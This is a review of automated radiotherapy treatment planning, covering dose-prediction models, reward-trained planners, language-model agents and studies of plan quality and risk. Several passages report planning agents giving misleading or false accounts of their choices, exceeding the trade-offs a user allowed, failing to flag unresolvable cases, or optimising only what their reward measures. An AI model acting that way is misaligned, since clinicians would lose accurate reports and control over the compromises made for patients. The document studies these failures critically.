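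Cheng and colleagues developed a way to steer the dose predictions of diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a dose map over many small steps. At some of these steps, their software measures how the map changes when it slightly raises the dose in one structure, and when it hides that structure's outline from the model. It then uses these changes to calculate a correction that moves each structure towards a requested dose while disturbing the rest of the map as little as possible. In five tests on three datasets, the method removed at least 97% of the gap between the predicted and requested doses. It also reduced the overall dose error by 7.8% on average.

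The requested doses in those main tests came from each patient's own reference plan, so they were known to be achievable together. A physician who requests 20 Gy for a gland has no assurance that this is compatible with the other doses. The model might produce a realistic-looking dose map with 20 Gy in the gland that no machine could deliver, and the optimiser would then determine where the plan departs from the map.

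The same problem can arise without any request if a patient's anatomy is unlike any in the training data. An ordinary prediction model returns a dose map for any input, including a patient with one kidney or a tumour of a rare shape, and the map gives no sign of being less certain. If the predicted dose to an organ is too high, the optimiser does little to reduce the dose further, and if it is too low, the optimiser may reduce target coverage to reach it.

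Public datasets can make this worse by removing variety. According to Gao and colleagues, the OpenKBP organisers changed the original target outlines and prescriptions to make the data more uniform. A model trained only on those cases has no examples of other prescriptions to learn from. Gao and colleagues kept the original prescriptions in their own dataset.

### Planners that learn from a reward

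In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score called the reward. In planning, the program typically raises or lowers the weight of an objective, the optimiser runs, and the reward depends on how much the plan has improved. Over many attempts on practice patients, the program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Past plans do not limit what such a planner can achieve, but somebody has to write a formula for what makes one plan better than another.

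Suppose the reward adds 10 points for each percentage point of target coverage and subtracts 1 point for each gray of mean dose to a parotid gland. The planner is then trained to give up a point of coverage whenever that spares the gland more than 10 Gy. A clinician could read this trade-off in the formula and object to it, but it is the same for every patient, and changing it usually means retraining the planner. The formula also doesn't show what the trained planner will do in a particular case, because the planner may have learned a poor way of earning the reward.

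A planner trained by reinforcement learning optimizes only what its reward measures. *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* describes a planner for breast cancer whose reward was based on changes in target coverage and dose evenness. It made plans within two minutes, with dose distributions comparable to clinical ones. Lowering the dose to the heart does not in itself increase such a reward, so something else has to protect the heart, such as the choice of beam directions.

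A planner can avoid a single fixed compromise by producing several plans. In *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026), a reinforcement-learning planner makes five plans for each patient, and the user picks one. If none is satisfactory, the user can type a request for changes, which a language model handles.

### Language models that adjust the objectives

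A large language model is a program trained on a lot of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software that carries out its written commands. In radiotherapy planning, the agent mostly takes over a human planner's trial and error. It receives the doses from the latest plan as text and writes new objectives or weights. The ordinary optimiser then calculates the beams, and the cycle repeats.

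In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that uses GPT-4.1 on 20 patients with head and neck cancer. "Zero-shot" means that the model was given no past plans as examples. It received the physician's goals for each patient, the current doses and penalties, and a history of its earlier attempts. The median dose to the left parotid gland averaged 19.2 Gy, compared with 22.7 Gy in the clinical plans, and the median dose to the pharynx averaged 39.9 Gy, compared with 47.5 Gy. The maximum brainstem dose was slightly higher, at 24.6 Gy compared with 22.1 Gy. Planning took less than five minutes in the paper's example case.

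Besides the patient's goals, the agent needed advice on how Eclipse responds to different settings, which Yang and colleagues included in the prompt, the written instructions to the model. For example, a planner has to ask for a lower dose than the one wanted, because squared penalties become too weak near the goal. When the researchers removed this kind of advice, the left parotid dose rose to 23.2 Gy. The average maximum dose to the spinal cord and the 5 mm around it rose from 44.5 to 48.9 Gy, above the 45 Gy limit in their example case.

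Other groups give the model examples or a memory. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes GPT-RadPlan, which had three approved plans to imitate. On 17 prostate and 13 head and neck cases, its plans were competitive with the clinical ones and better on several measures. DOLA, a prostate planner tested on 18 patients, had ten attempts per patient and could look up three of its earlier ones. *Large Language Model Agents for Automated Radiotherapy Planning* reports that DOLA's reward put target coverage first and included the requirements of a clinical trial.

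SAGE is a related agent for radiosurgery of tumours that have spread to the brain. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) used it to replan treatment for 41 patients. Median target coverage was 96.8%, compared with 96.5% in the clinical plans, and none of the four main measures differed significantly. SAGE's plans gave a significantly lower dose to the right cochlea, part of the inner ear. The agent clearly wasn't much worse on the main measures, though the lack of a significant difference in 41 patients does not prove that the plans were equally good.

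One medical physicist reviewed each plan and either accepted it or sent it back with a standard request to fit the dose more closely to the target. The fit improved significantly after the request, so the agent can follow a simple instruction. The study does not show how the agent would respond to a physician's specific wishes for one patient.

Miao and colleagues compared language models with conventional search methods. In their RadOncGym, an agent receives a predicted dose and can adjust 12 weights, each between 0.25 and 4. They paired each of 60 head and neck patients with ten predictions, giving 600 cases. Each method could run the full optimiser three times per case, with a fast approximate scorer to help choose which weights to try. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the average violation of the clinical criteria by 0.61 Gy compared with leaving all the weights at 1. The best conventional method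 reduced it by 0.23 Gy under the same conditions, and by 0.65 Gy when allowed 16 full runs.

The language model's main advantage was therefore that it found good weights in fewer runs. Only 20.5% of its plans met every criterion, compared with 13.0% when all weights were 1. The test also left out the steps that turn beamlets into leaf movements.

### Where an agent's compromise sits

A clinician can read an agent's prompt, so part of the agent's compromise is easier to inspect than the inner workings of a dose predictor. RadOncGym prompts the model to "preserve target coverage before pursuing discretionary OAR gains", where OAR stands for organ at risk. This instruction is close to the first line of a wish-list, and a clinic could change it quickly, but it only influences the model and doesn't bind it as a wish-list binds an optimiser. With the same setup, the average improvement was 0.61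 Gy with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.49 Gy with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.41 Gy with Qwen3.6-27B. A clinic that replaces its language model may therefore get different plans from the same prompt.

The rule for choosing the final plan can matter more than the prompt. RadOncGym keeps the plan with the lowest average violation over its ten criteria. Exceeding the spinal cord limit by one gray, which could paralyse the patient, raises this average as much as exceeding a salivary gland limit by one gray. Once the gland's dose is below 26 Gy, reducing it further does not lower the average.

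SAGE similarly stops as soon as a plan meets every goal. In later records of 39 SAGE runs, 28 ended after a single dose calculation. The agent did not search for better plans in those runs, though the ones it accepted may have been excellent.

When a physician's goals are incomplete, the model may set its own priorities. Yang and colleagues explain that when a parotid gland overlaps the target heavily, physicians sometimes give no numerical dose goal and only ask the planner to minimise the dose. Human planners then tend to concentrate on other organs, while the agent kept trying to spare the gland, so its parotid doses varied less between patients. This consistency may be welcome, but in those cases the agent was applying a priority that the physician had not stated.

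Wang and colleagues' proton planner goes furthest in letting the user state a priority. They retrained its language model, Qwen3-14B, on 42 example requests with answers that GPT drafted and the researchers corrected. A second training stage rewarded answers that another language model judged close to the corrected ones. Those 42 answers therefore partly determine how the planner balances competing goals, and a user cannot see that part of the compromise. The system does show its proposed changes and asks for confirmation before it runs the optimiser.

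They tested it with eight requests for five patients. In one, the user asked for less dose to the right parotid gland without loss elsewhere, and the mean dose to the gland fell from 28.8 to 21.1 Gy with almost no change in coverage. The model without retraining only lowered it to 26.0 Gy.

Another request was to lower the dose to the left parotid gland and improve coverage of the high-dose target, accepting worse sparing of a different gland if necessary. The parotid dose fell from 30.7 to 21.8 Gy, but coverage of the high-dose target got slightly worse. In a neighbouring target, the share receiving the full prescribed dose dropped from 98.2% to 96.9%. Wang and colleagues call the trade worthwhile, and many physicians might agree, but the user had only offered to accept worse sparing of the other gland.

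### Is a written rationale evidence of how the agent chose?

Many of these agents write an explanation for each change, and Nusrat and colleagues present these explanations as logs that staff can audit. The stated reasons explain how a plan came about only if they are true and led to the changes. Staff can check the facts against the planning system, but they will find it harder to check whether a reason led to a change, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any change.

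The amount of reasoning a model writes out is a poor guide to the quality of its plans. Nusrat and colleagues compared a model trained to write out intermediate steps with one that was not, and counted 609 instances of "trade-off deliberation" in the first model's text and 7 in the second's. They found these mainly by searching for words such as "balance", "prioritize" and "versus", and checked a random 10% by hand. Yet median target coverage was similar, at 96.8% with the first model and 96.2% with the second. The planning model in RadOncGym returns only the weights it chooses, without an explanation, and still beat the conventional methods.

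A fluent explanation can be factually wrong. In Wang and colleagues' test, the unretrained model had to reduce the dose to the left optic nerve. It wrote that an earlier plan had brought the dose down to 30.04 Gy by raising the weight of the nerve's objective to 2.0. The dose was correct, but the earlier plan had kept the weight at 1.0 and used a stricter dose limit, 26.46 Gy instead of 54 Gy. The model then raised the weight to 2.0 but left the limit at 54 Gy, and the nerve's dose fell by only 0.15 Gy. The model may really have acted on the false reason, since the change matches it. A physician would have noticed the mistake only by looking up the earlier plan's settings.

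In one example from Yang and colleagues, the facts the agent stated were correct. The agent had tightened the jawbone objective to 58 Gy, but the dose stayed near 70 Gy and the penalty rose sharply. It wrote that further sparing would be difficult and might reduce target coverage, and it relaxed the objective. A human planner could have written the same explanation. To test whether the rising penalty led the agent to relax the objective, the researchers would have to replay that step with a lower penalty and see whether it still did so. They say that asking for written reasoning made the agent more accurate, but their comparison removed the planning advice from the prompt and kept the reasoning.

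The most direct evidence comes from tasks with a known right answer. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested planning agents on requests for 30 head and neck patients, some of which no plan could satisfy. In ten of the requests, the target overlapped the jawbone. Suppose the two share 100 voxels, the small boxes into which the scan is divided. Each shared voxel must get either too little dose for the target or too much for the jawbone. If the goals allow 30 voxels to get too little and 40 to get too much, any plan will leave at least 30 voxels over the allowed number. The agent should then stop and ask for human review.

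In one system, a commercial language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the request and either stopped or passed it to a planning script. It stopped in only half of its attempts at the overlap requests, although the case summary contained the numbers it needed to show the conflict. A short hand-written calculation caught nine of the ten conflicts. When the model passed an overlap request on, its explanation stated that no incompatibility had been demonstrated. This was true only because the model had not demonstrated one itself, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the model had checked and found no conflict.

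Agents seem to describe plans more reliably than they explain decisions. Nusrat and Thind also found that, in the 39 SAGE runs mentioned above, all 88 of the agent's replies correctly named the goals that the current plan failed. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan evaluator in which ordinary software does the calculations and a language model only reports the results. The model's summaries agreed with the calculated results in every test.

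In four of the SAGE runs, one goal failed at every attempt, and the agent kept trying because its instructions gave it no way to stop. For one patient, the instructions did include a rule to flag the case if the maximum dose was still too high after four attempts, but the agent never flagged it. The software showed the model only its last three attempts, so at the seventh attempt it counted three in its written reasoning and put off the flag. That reasoning helped the researchers find the cause, but they also had to know what information the model had received.

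The logs of the software's actions also revealed a fault that the final dose figures would not have shown. In one reply, the agent shortened its list of seven objectives, and only the first reached Eclipse. The system calculated no new dose in that attempt or the next.

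## Are automated plans as good as plans made by people?

Researchers compare automated and manual plans by measuring the doses to the organs and the target, asking physicians whether each plan is acceptable, asking them which of two plans they would use, or tracking patients' outcomes. Few studies track outcomes, because doing so takes years and many patients. These methods can give conflicting results. Physicians may not prefer a plan that has lower organ doses, and the plan they do prefer may make no difference to the patient's outcome.

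### Doses to the organs

The largest dose comparison for head and neck cancer comes from Stanford University, where planners have used the clinic's own script since April 2020. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* describes how it works. Once a physician has approved the outlines, the planner starts the script, which takes less than five minutes to place the beams, create extra regions for steering the dose, and fill in the first objectives. The planner then checks the set-up and can correct it before the slower stage begins.

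In that second stage, the script first makes a plan for the target alone, which shows how much dose spills into each organ when the plan doesn't try to spare it. A neural network uses this plan and the patient's anatomy to predict the dose, and the script sets objectives for this patient. It then runs the optimiser, marks any spots where the dose is too high or too low, adjusts the objectives and runs it again, up to five times. The stage takes 50 to 60 minutes, or 15 to 20 with a graphics processor.

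The Stanford researchers tested the script on ten past patients before using it in the clinic. Three years later, they compared the last 500 manual plans (January 2017 to March 2020) with the first 500 from the script (April 2020 to March 2023):

| Organ and measure | 500 manual plans | 500 script plans | Change in the ten replanned patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem, maximum | 29.8 Gy | 26.2 Gy | −5.1 Gy |
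| Spinal cord, maximum | 30.8 Gy | 28.7 Gy | −2.9 Gy |
| Parotid gland on the tumour side, mean | 34.0 Gy | 30.0 Gy | −4.8 Gy |
| Opposite parotid gland, mean | 19.6 Gy | 18.2 Gy | −2.2 Gy |
| Opposite submandibular gland, mean | 38.9 Gy | 34.7 Gy | −3.6 Gy |
| Pharynx, mean | 37.7 Gy | 36.7 Gy | −2.0 Gy |
| Oesophagus, mean | 15.9 Gy | 16.7 Gy | −3.9 Gy |

The mean dose to the oral cavity also fell, from 31.5 to 29.0 Gy, and the volume of jawbone receiving 70 Gy fell from 1.7 to 0.7 cubic centimetres. The differences for the pharynx and oesophagus in the large groups were not statistically significant. The researchers state that the script's plans achieved the required target coverage, although their table of 30 dose measures does not include any for coverage.

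This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the script's effect from the effects of other changes. If Stanford's physicians outlined organs differently after 2020, or became stricter about the parotid glands, the result would look like an effect of the script. The mix of patients also changed, with cancers of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, falling from 35.4% to 28.2% of cases. These cancers often receive about 70 Gy, so their smaller share could account for some of the fall in jawbone volume receiving 70 Gy.

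The second group might also have left out difficult patients. The researchers say the script has a limited ability to allow for earlier radiation treatment. If planners handled such cases by hand, they would be counted among the manual plans before 2020 but left out of the comparison afterwards. This probably didn't happen often, since the clinic took 39 months to make the first 500 plans and 36 months to make the second 500, but if the clinic was growing, more patients could have been left out.

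The ten replanned patients each had both a manual and an automated plan, so the two can be compared within the same patient. For the brainstem, spinal cord and salivary glands, the dose changes in these ten are about as large as the differences between the large groups, so the script probably lowers those doses by a few gray. The apparent benefit to the oesophagus did not persist in routine use.

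The smaller differences may be less certain than they look, because the paper's p-values (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) seem to come from one-sided tests, which halve the usual figure. For the submandibular gland on the tumour side, a two-sided test using the published averages and spreads gives about 0.52, compared with 0.275 in the paper. If all the p-values are one-sided, the reductions for the brainstem, spinal cord and tumour-side parotid gland remain clearly significant, but those for the larynx and lips do not.

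The 500 script plans also include changes that dosimetrists and physicians made before approval. The comparison is therefore between planners with a script and planners without one, which is more useful to a clinic but is weaker evidence of what the script can do alone. Human changes may matter in head and neck cancer. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Kaderka and colleagues in which people refined plans from a knowledge-based system. Their changes did not significantly affect organ doses in prostate and lung cancer, but reduced them by a clinically relevant amount in head and neck cancer.

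The Stanford researchers warn against reading their results as a direct comparison of the two groups, but their conclusion calls the organ sparing "superior".

Some comparisons show no clear advantage for automation. In *From data to treatment plan*, automated plans for 60 breast cancer patients did not differ significantly from the clinical plans on any dose measure. *A retrospective study of automatic progressive optimization for lung cancer radiotherapy plans* found better doses with automation but notes that part of the advantage may come from a different planning system and treatment machine.

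The dose measure can also determine which plan looks better. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, made automated plans for 50 men at a cancer centre in Guangzhou. The share of the rectum receiving 50 Gy was 18.0%, compared with 22.6% in the manual plans, and the mean rectal dose was 36.9 Gy, compared with 40.4 Gy. But the maximum rectal dose was higher, at 70.0 Gy compared with 68.1 Gy, and the share receiving 65 Gy was about 5% in both. Automated planning had mainly reduced moderate doses. A clinic that prioritises limiting the highest rectal doses, as Rotterdam did in its wish-list, would see little benefit or a slight loss.

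### Would a physician accept the plan?

Physicians consider things that dose measures miss, such as where in an organ the dose falls. At Stanford, five radiation oncologists reviewed the automated and manual plans for each of the ten test patients without knowing which was which. They judged the automated plan acceptable in 47 of 50 reviews (94%) and the manual plan in 43 of 50 (86%), a difference of four judgements.

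Oncologists from the specialty judged the manual plans fit for use only 86% of the time, although the hospital had already treated patients with them. The Stanford paper cites a similar result from Olanrewaju and colleagues, in which 14 head and neck specialists reviewed plans for 50 patients and found 88% of the automated plans usable, but only 78% of the clinical ones. An acceptance rate below 100% therefore doesn't show that automated plans are worse than what patients get now, and it is hard to interpret unless the same review includes manual plans.

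The rate also depends on how researchers put the question. Huang and colleagues had three physicians review an automated and a manual plan for each of 20 men, which gave 60 judgements of each kind:

| Judgement | Manual plans | Automated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Could be approved for treatment | 55 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| "Perfect" on a five-point scale | 27 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| "Acceptable" | 21 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
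| "Unacceptable" (the three lowest points) | 12 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

Manual plans had a failure rate of 20% on the scale and 8% when physicians were asked whether they would approve them. In at least seven judgements, therefore, a physician rated a manual plan unacceptable but was still willing to approve it. One explanation is that the scale's middle point covers plans that need only minor changes, which a physician might ideally request but not insist on in practice.

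The automated planner also had an advantage in this review because Huang and colleagues drew the 20 men from those whose automated plan had succeeded at the first attempt, only half of the 50. So the physicians never saw the cases in which a physicist had to change the priorities and try again. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the planning system.

ARCHERY is the largest study to use acceptability as its main result. It tested the Radiation Planning Assistant, the system in Court and colleagues' experiment, at six public hospitals in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. Aggarwal, Court and colleagues (2023) set out its design in advance. For cervical and head and neck cancer, the treating physician outlines the visible tumour and the software does everything else from the CT scan. For prostate cancer, the software also outlines the target. The hospital makes its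 own plan in the usual way, without seeing the automated one, and uses its own plan to treat the patient.

The acceptance standard covers both the outlines and the doses. Two radiation oncologists with more than ten years' experience score the outlines from 1 to 4. If they disagree on whether the outlines are acceptable, a third decides. A score of 4 means that no edits are needed, and 3 means minor edits with no major effect expected on the outcome. Software then checks the plan against the dose limits. If the plan breaks one, two reviewers consider whether there was a good reason, such as a very large tumour. The automated plan passes only if both its outlines and its doses score 3 or 4. This is stricter than the Stanford review, in which a physician had approved the outlines before the script began.

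Aggarwal and colleagues expected 95% of plans to pass. They planned for 330 patients with each type of cancer, enough to show that the true rate was above 90%, and wrote that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate of, for example, 80%. Aggarwal presented the first results at ESTRO's congress in May 2026. According to King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026), the trial recruited more than 1,000 patients, with these results:

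| Cancer | Plans that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Cervical | more than 95% |
| Prostate | 85% |
| Head and neck | due later in 2026 |

The cervical result meets the target but the prostate result does not, although the announcement describes the latter as still suitable for routine use. With 330 men, an observed rate of 85% means the true rate is probably between 81% and 89%. This is below the protocol's target of more than 90% and close to the rate that clinicians were expected to reject.

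Whether 85% is good enough depends on how the hospitals' own plans would have scored, and ARCHERY did not put those through the same review. The reviews in Stanford and Guangzhou suggest that some would have failed. It also depends on what patients would get otherwise. In low-income countries, only about 10% of the people who need radiotherapy get it, largely because of a shortage of staff. Aggarwal said in a University College London announcement carried by ecancer that the software cuts planning from many hours over several weeks to just over an hour. A well-staffed hospital gains less from this, but one that has to turn patients away could reasonably accept software whose prostate plans need major edits one time in seven, provided that someone finds those plans.

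The results also don't extend to everyone with these cancers, because the trial excludes patients who need radiotherapy after surgery and those with metal in the treated area, such as an artificial hip, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022). The entry also records that the investigators reworded the main outcome in July 2025, while they were still recruiting. A late change can be a warning sign, but the new wording matches the 2023 protocol.

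A planner can have a high overall approval rate and still work badly for some groups of patients. The Stanford paper describes a head and neck planner that Jaworski and colleagues tested on 52 patients. Reviewers found 86% of its plans safe to use unchanged, including every plan for cancers of the oropharynx, larynx and hypopharynx. The plans that needed major revision or rejection were more often for less common sites, such as the sinuses and nasopharynx. A hospital that treats many patients with cancers at these sites would be able to use fewer than 86% of the plans unchanged.

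### Which plan would the physician choose?

Two acceptable plans can still differ in quality, so researchers also ask physicians to choose between them. Most of the Stanford oncologists preferred the automated plan for seven of the ten patients and the manual plan for two; the plans for the remaining patient were judged equivalent. In Guangzhou, the physicians chose the automated plan in 45 of 60 comparisons. These choices did not affect anyone's treatment in either study.

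*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of an automated planner for prostate cancer at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The planner finds the most similar patients among 99 earlier ones and infers the dose from their plans. The treating oncologists compared its plan with a human planner's without knowing which was which. They did this for 50 men whose treatment was already over and for another 50 who then received whichever plan the oncologist picked.

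| | Exercise | Real treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The researchers attribute the drop to physicians judging differently when a patient's care is at stake. Thomas Purdie, one of the physicists, said in the hospital network's announcement (UHN, 2021) that the stakes may influence their judgement even after thorough validation. This is plausible, since an oncologist who will meet the patient the next morning may go through more slices and notice a flaw that would not matter in an exercise. The oncologists did not know which plan came from the machine, so distrust of machines can't explain the drop unless they could tell the plans apart.

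Other explanations also fit the figures. In the exercise, the machine's plans were compared with old plans that someone had made on an ordinary working day. In the second phase they were compared with new ones, and planners may try harder when they know that a colleague will compare their work with a machine's. The two groups were also made up of different men, though they were similar in age and disease. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but with about 50 men in each group, the true drop could be anywhere from 5 to 39 percentage points. With groups this small, 61% is also not clearly different from an even split. The study therefore shows that in real treatment the machine's plans were about as attractive as the human ones, and perhaps somewhat more so.

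*A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same centre, enrolled 61 children and adults with brain tumours. It had no exercise phase for comparison. The oncologist usually chose from three anonymous plans, two made by human planners and one by the machine, and the hospital delivered the chosen plan. Machine plans made up 34.5% of the plans on offer and 36.1% of those chosen. The oncologists found 54 of 58 machine plans (93%) and 103 of 110 manual plans (94%) acceptable.

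Tsang and colleagues also asked the oncologists to guess which plan was the machine's. They were right about half the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The difference was not statistically significant, but the blinding may have been slightly imperfect. Even so, the oncologists did not avoid the machine's plans. This is some evidence against the idea that the Toronto physicians in the prostate study recognised the machine's plans and avoided them when the treatment was real, but it does not rule out the other explanations. A better test would show the same pairs of plans to the same oncologists twice, once before treatment and once long afterwards, so that only the stakes differed.

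The hospital adopted the planner despite the drop. By June 2021, most of its prostate patients received machine-generated plans, according to UHN. Building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company that sells planning software.

Even a realistic head-to-head choice does not show how much better the preferred plan is. Another physician might also choose differently, as the disagreements between oncologists over lung plans showed.

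### Do patients do better?

Neither the Stanford study nor ARCHERY can show whether automated plans are as good as manual ones. The Stanford study collected no data on side effects, and ARCHERY's patients all received the manual plan. In the ARCHERY protocol, Aggarwal and colleagues expect no important differences in side effects or tumour control if a plan meets the acceptance criteria. They may well be right, but this assumes that the criteria cover what matters to patients, which is uncertain.

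There is good evidence that bad plans harm patients. The best known comes from TROG 02.02, an international trial of a drug for advanced head and neck cancer in which all patients also had radiotherapy. Peters and colleagues reviewed the plans afterwards in *Critical impact of radiotherapy protocol compliance and quality* (2010). Two-year survival was 70% among the 502 patients whose plans had followed the protocol from the start, compared with 50% among the 87 whose plans had major deficiencies.

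The plans may not account for the whole gap, because patients were not assigned to bad plans at random. Major deficiencies were much more common at hospitals that had enrolled fewer than five patients (about 30%) than at those that had enrolled twenty or more (about 5%), and small hospitals may also have managed chemotherapy or complications less well. Still, major deficiencies were those that reviewers expected to reduce tumour control, and control was worse in the patients whose plans had them. Two years after treatment, the cancer had not returned in or near the original site in 54% of these patients, compared with 78% of the others.

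In the randomised PARSPORT trial, Nutting and colleagues (2011) compared an older technique with one that spares the parotid glands. A year later, 74% of patients treated with the older technique had at least moderate dryness of the mouth, compared with 38% of those treated with the sparing technique. Lower doses to these glands therefore help patients, but PARSPORT lowered the dose to the spared gland by far more than the 1.4 Gy or 4 Gy seen at Stanford. A 4 Gy reduction from 34 Gy probably lowers the risk to that gland by some percentage points, since the risk rises fairly steeply with dose around that level. A 1.4 Gy reduction from 19.6 Gy may be too small for anyone to notice.

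TROG 02.02 suggests that an automated planner could do more good by preventing seriously deficient plans than by slightly lowering the average organ dose. If so, ARCHERY's measure is better than it first appears, because a plan fails when it needs edits that could affect the chance of cure or cause additional side effects. The benefit would also depend on the hospital, since one that sees few head and neck patients has more bad plans to prevent than Stanford does. In the reanalysis of the RTOG 0126 prostate trial, knowledge-based replanning likewise lowered the predicted risk of rectal side effects most for the men with the worst original plans.

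A few researchers have followed patients treated with automated or computer-guided plans. Baroudi and colleagues describe a study in which Fried and colleagues examined treatment for oropharyngeal cancer before and after planners began using predicted dose-volume histograms as a guide. They found that doses and patient-reported outcomes were better afterward. Like the Stanford study, theirs compared patients treated in different periods.

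In the 2026 ESTRO abstract book, van Bruggen and colleagues compared two groups of patients who had proton therapy for the same cancer at Groningen. A deep-learning planner made the plans for 88 patients, and dosimetrists adjusted them where necessary. The other 132 were recent patients with manual plans. In the last week of treatment, 48.9% of the deep-learning group and 46.2% of the manual group had severe difficulty swallowing, and 12.5% and 10.6%, respectively, reported a severely dry mouth. Neither difference was statistically significant.

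Mean organ doses were also similar in the two groups, apart from one swallowing muscle, so similar side effects would be expected. The result is reassuring about gross harm but imprecise, since the true rate of severe swallowing problems with the automated planner could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower to 16 points higher. The patients were not randomised, and follow-up ended at six months, too early to learn much about late injuries or whether the cancer returned.

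Randomised evidence may come from a Mayo Clinic trial, *A Randomized Evaluation Of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning*, which compares planning assisted by machine learning with standard planning and measures early side effects and patients' own reports. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Randomized Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning* lists head and neck cancer as the condition, RapidPlan as the software and the trial as completed, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The target was 204 participants at six sites, according to Syfrah. If half received each kind of planning, and severe swallowing problems are as common as at Groningen, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Dose changes of a few gray are unlikely to produce an effect that large, so a finding of no difference would not rule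 out a modest benefit or harm.

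## What can go wrong when planning is automated?

Comparisons of plan quality reveal little about rare mistakes. A fault that affects one patient in 500 would probably not occur in a study of 50 patients, and if it did, it would barely change the average dose. Hospitals therefore try to list what could go wrong and decide which failures need extra checks before they start using a new planning system.

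### Scoring failures in advance

The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists how each step of the work could fail and why. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on how likely it is, how badly it would harm the patient, and how hard it would be to detect in time. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk score between 1 and 1,000.

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, applied the method to a version of the Radiation Planning Assistant that planned cervical cancer treatment with four fixed beams. The highest score concerned the isocentre, the point in the body at which all the beams aim. The software finds this point using three small markers that therapists put on the patient's skin and that show up on the CT scan. It may mistake something else on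 the skin, such as a wire, for a marker and aim every beam at the wrong place.

| | Score | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 7 | happens in 1% of cases |
| Severity | 9 | very serious injury, or far too little dose to the tumour |
| Difficulty of detection | 8 | goes unnoticed 20% of the time |
| Risk score | 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 | |

On these figures, about one patient in 500 would receive wrongly aimed treatment. The developers added a guided manual check and a second program that looks for the markers in a different way and flags the plan for a person if the two programs disagree. These additions lowered the detection score from 8 to 5 and the risk score to 315. A detection score of 5 means that 2% of failures go unnoticed, so the estimated share of patients treated wrongly falls tenfold, to one in 5,000, but the risk score falls by only 38%. The scores can rank failures roughly,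 but a score of 500 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 250.

The whole analysis covered 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes. The average risk score was 91 without the added checks and 68 with them, and the number of items scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. This improvement is an estimate. The team assumed, for example, that a "very effective" check would miss 20% of the failures that had previously gone undetected, and did not measure how many it caught. They ran the software on about 500 patient scans to see how often some faults occurred, but most of the listed failures never appeared, so they estimated those rates too.

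The added checks made no difference to two of the highest-scoring failures. One was a physician approving the plan without a thorough review, which scored 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 both before and after. The other was a physician forgetting to change the prescribed dose from the form's default, which is the usual dose for the type of case. Later reviewers may miss this error because they see the dose they would expect.

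### A workflow with one review at the end

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) asked eight European radiotherapy centres to score the risks of a hypothetical workflow. A physician would assign the patient to the workflow and staff would take the CT scan. Software would then do everything else, with no automatic checks along the way, before a radiation oncologist and a medical physicist reviewed the result. Each centre formed a team of at least one oncologist, one radiation therapist and two physicists.

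Some teams score more harshly than others, so the researchers divided each centre's scores by that centre's highest score. They then took the worst failure at each step and averaged over the centres. The highest possible result is 1.

| Step | Average normalised risk | Standard deviation between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Automated contouring | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Automated planning | 0.25 | 0.18 |
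| CT scan | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Assigning the patient to the workflow | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Software that runs the steps in order | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The centres disagreed too much for the difference between 0.46 and 0.44 to be meaningful. The low score for the orchestrating software is clearer, but the teams were judging software that nobody had written, so they had no actual bugs to consider. None of these figures is a count of real errors, and because they were normalised, they cannot be used to measure how dangerous the workflow would be overall.

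The high score for manual review is also partly due to the design of the European study, which had no automatic checks. The reviewers were the only safeguard, so any error they missed would reach the patient. A real clinic would probably add checks. But the concern does not depend entirely on this design, because Kisling and colleagues included automatic checks and a missing physician review still ranked second on their list.

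### Planted errors and a deep-learning planner

A team can also test its assumptions by planting errors and seeing whether people notice. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) did this with the Radiation Planning Assistant in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. They told participants the test was about how easy the system was to use and did not mention that some cases contained errors.

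Four trainee radiation oncologists compared the physician's prescription with the request form for the software. Two missed that the form listed the wrong lymph nodes. All four had found the form confusing, so the developers rearranged it to separate the left and right sides of the neck. Five new trainees then caught every error. With so few people, this is only an encouraging sign, but rearranging a form takes little effort.

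Four of five radiation therapists caught all the errors in the CT scans. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but got distracted and approved the scans anyway. A failure analysis might wrongly list this as a failure of detection.

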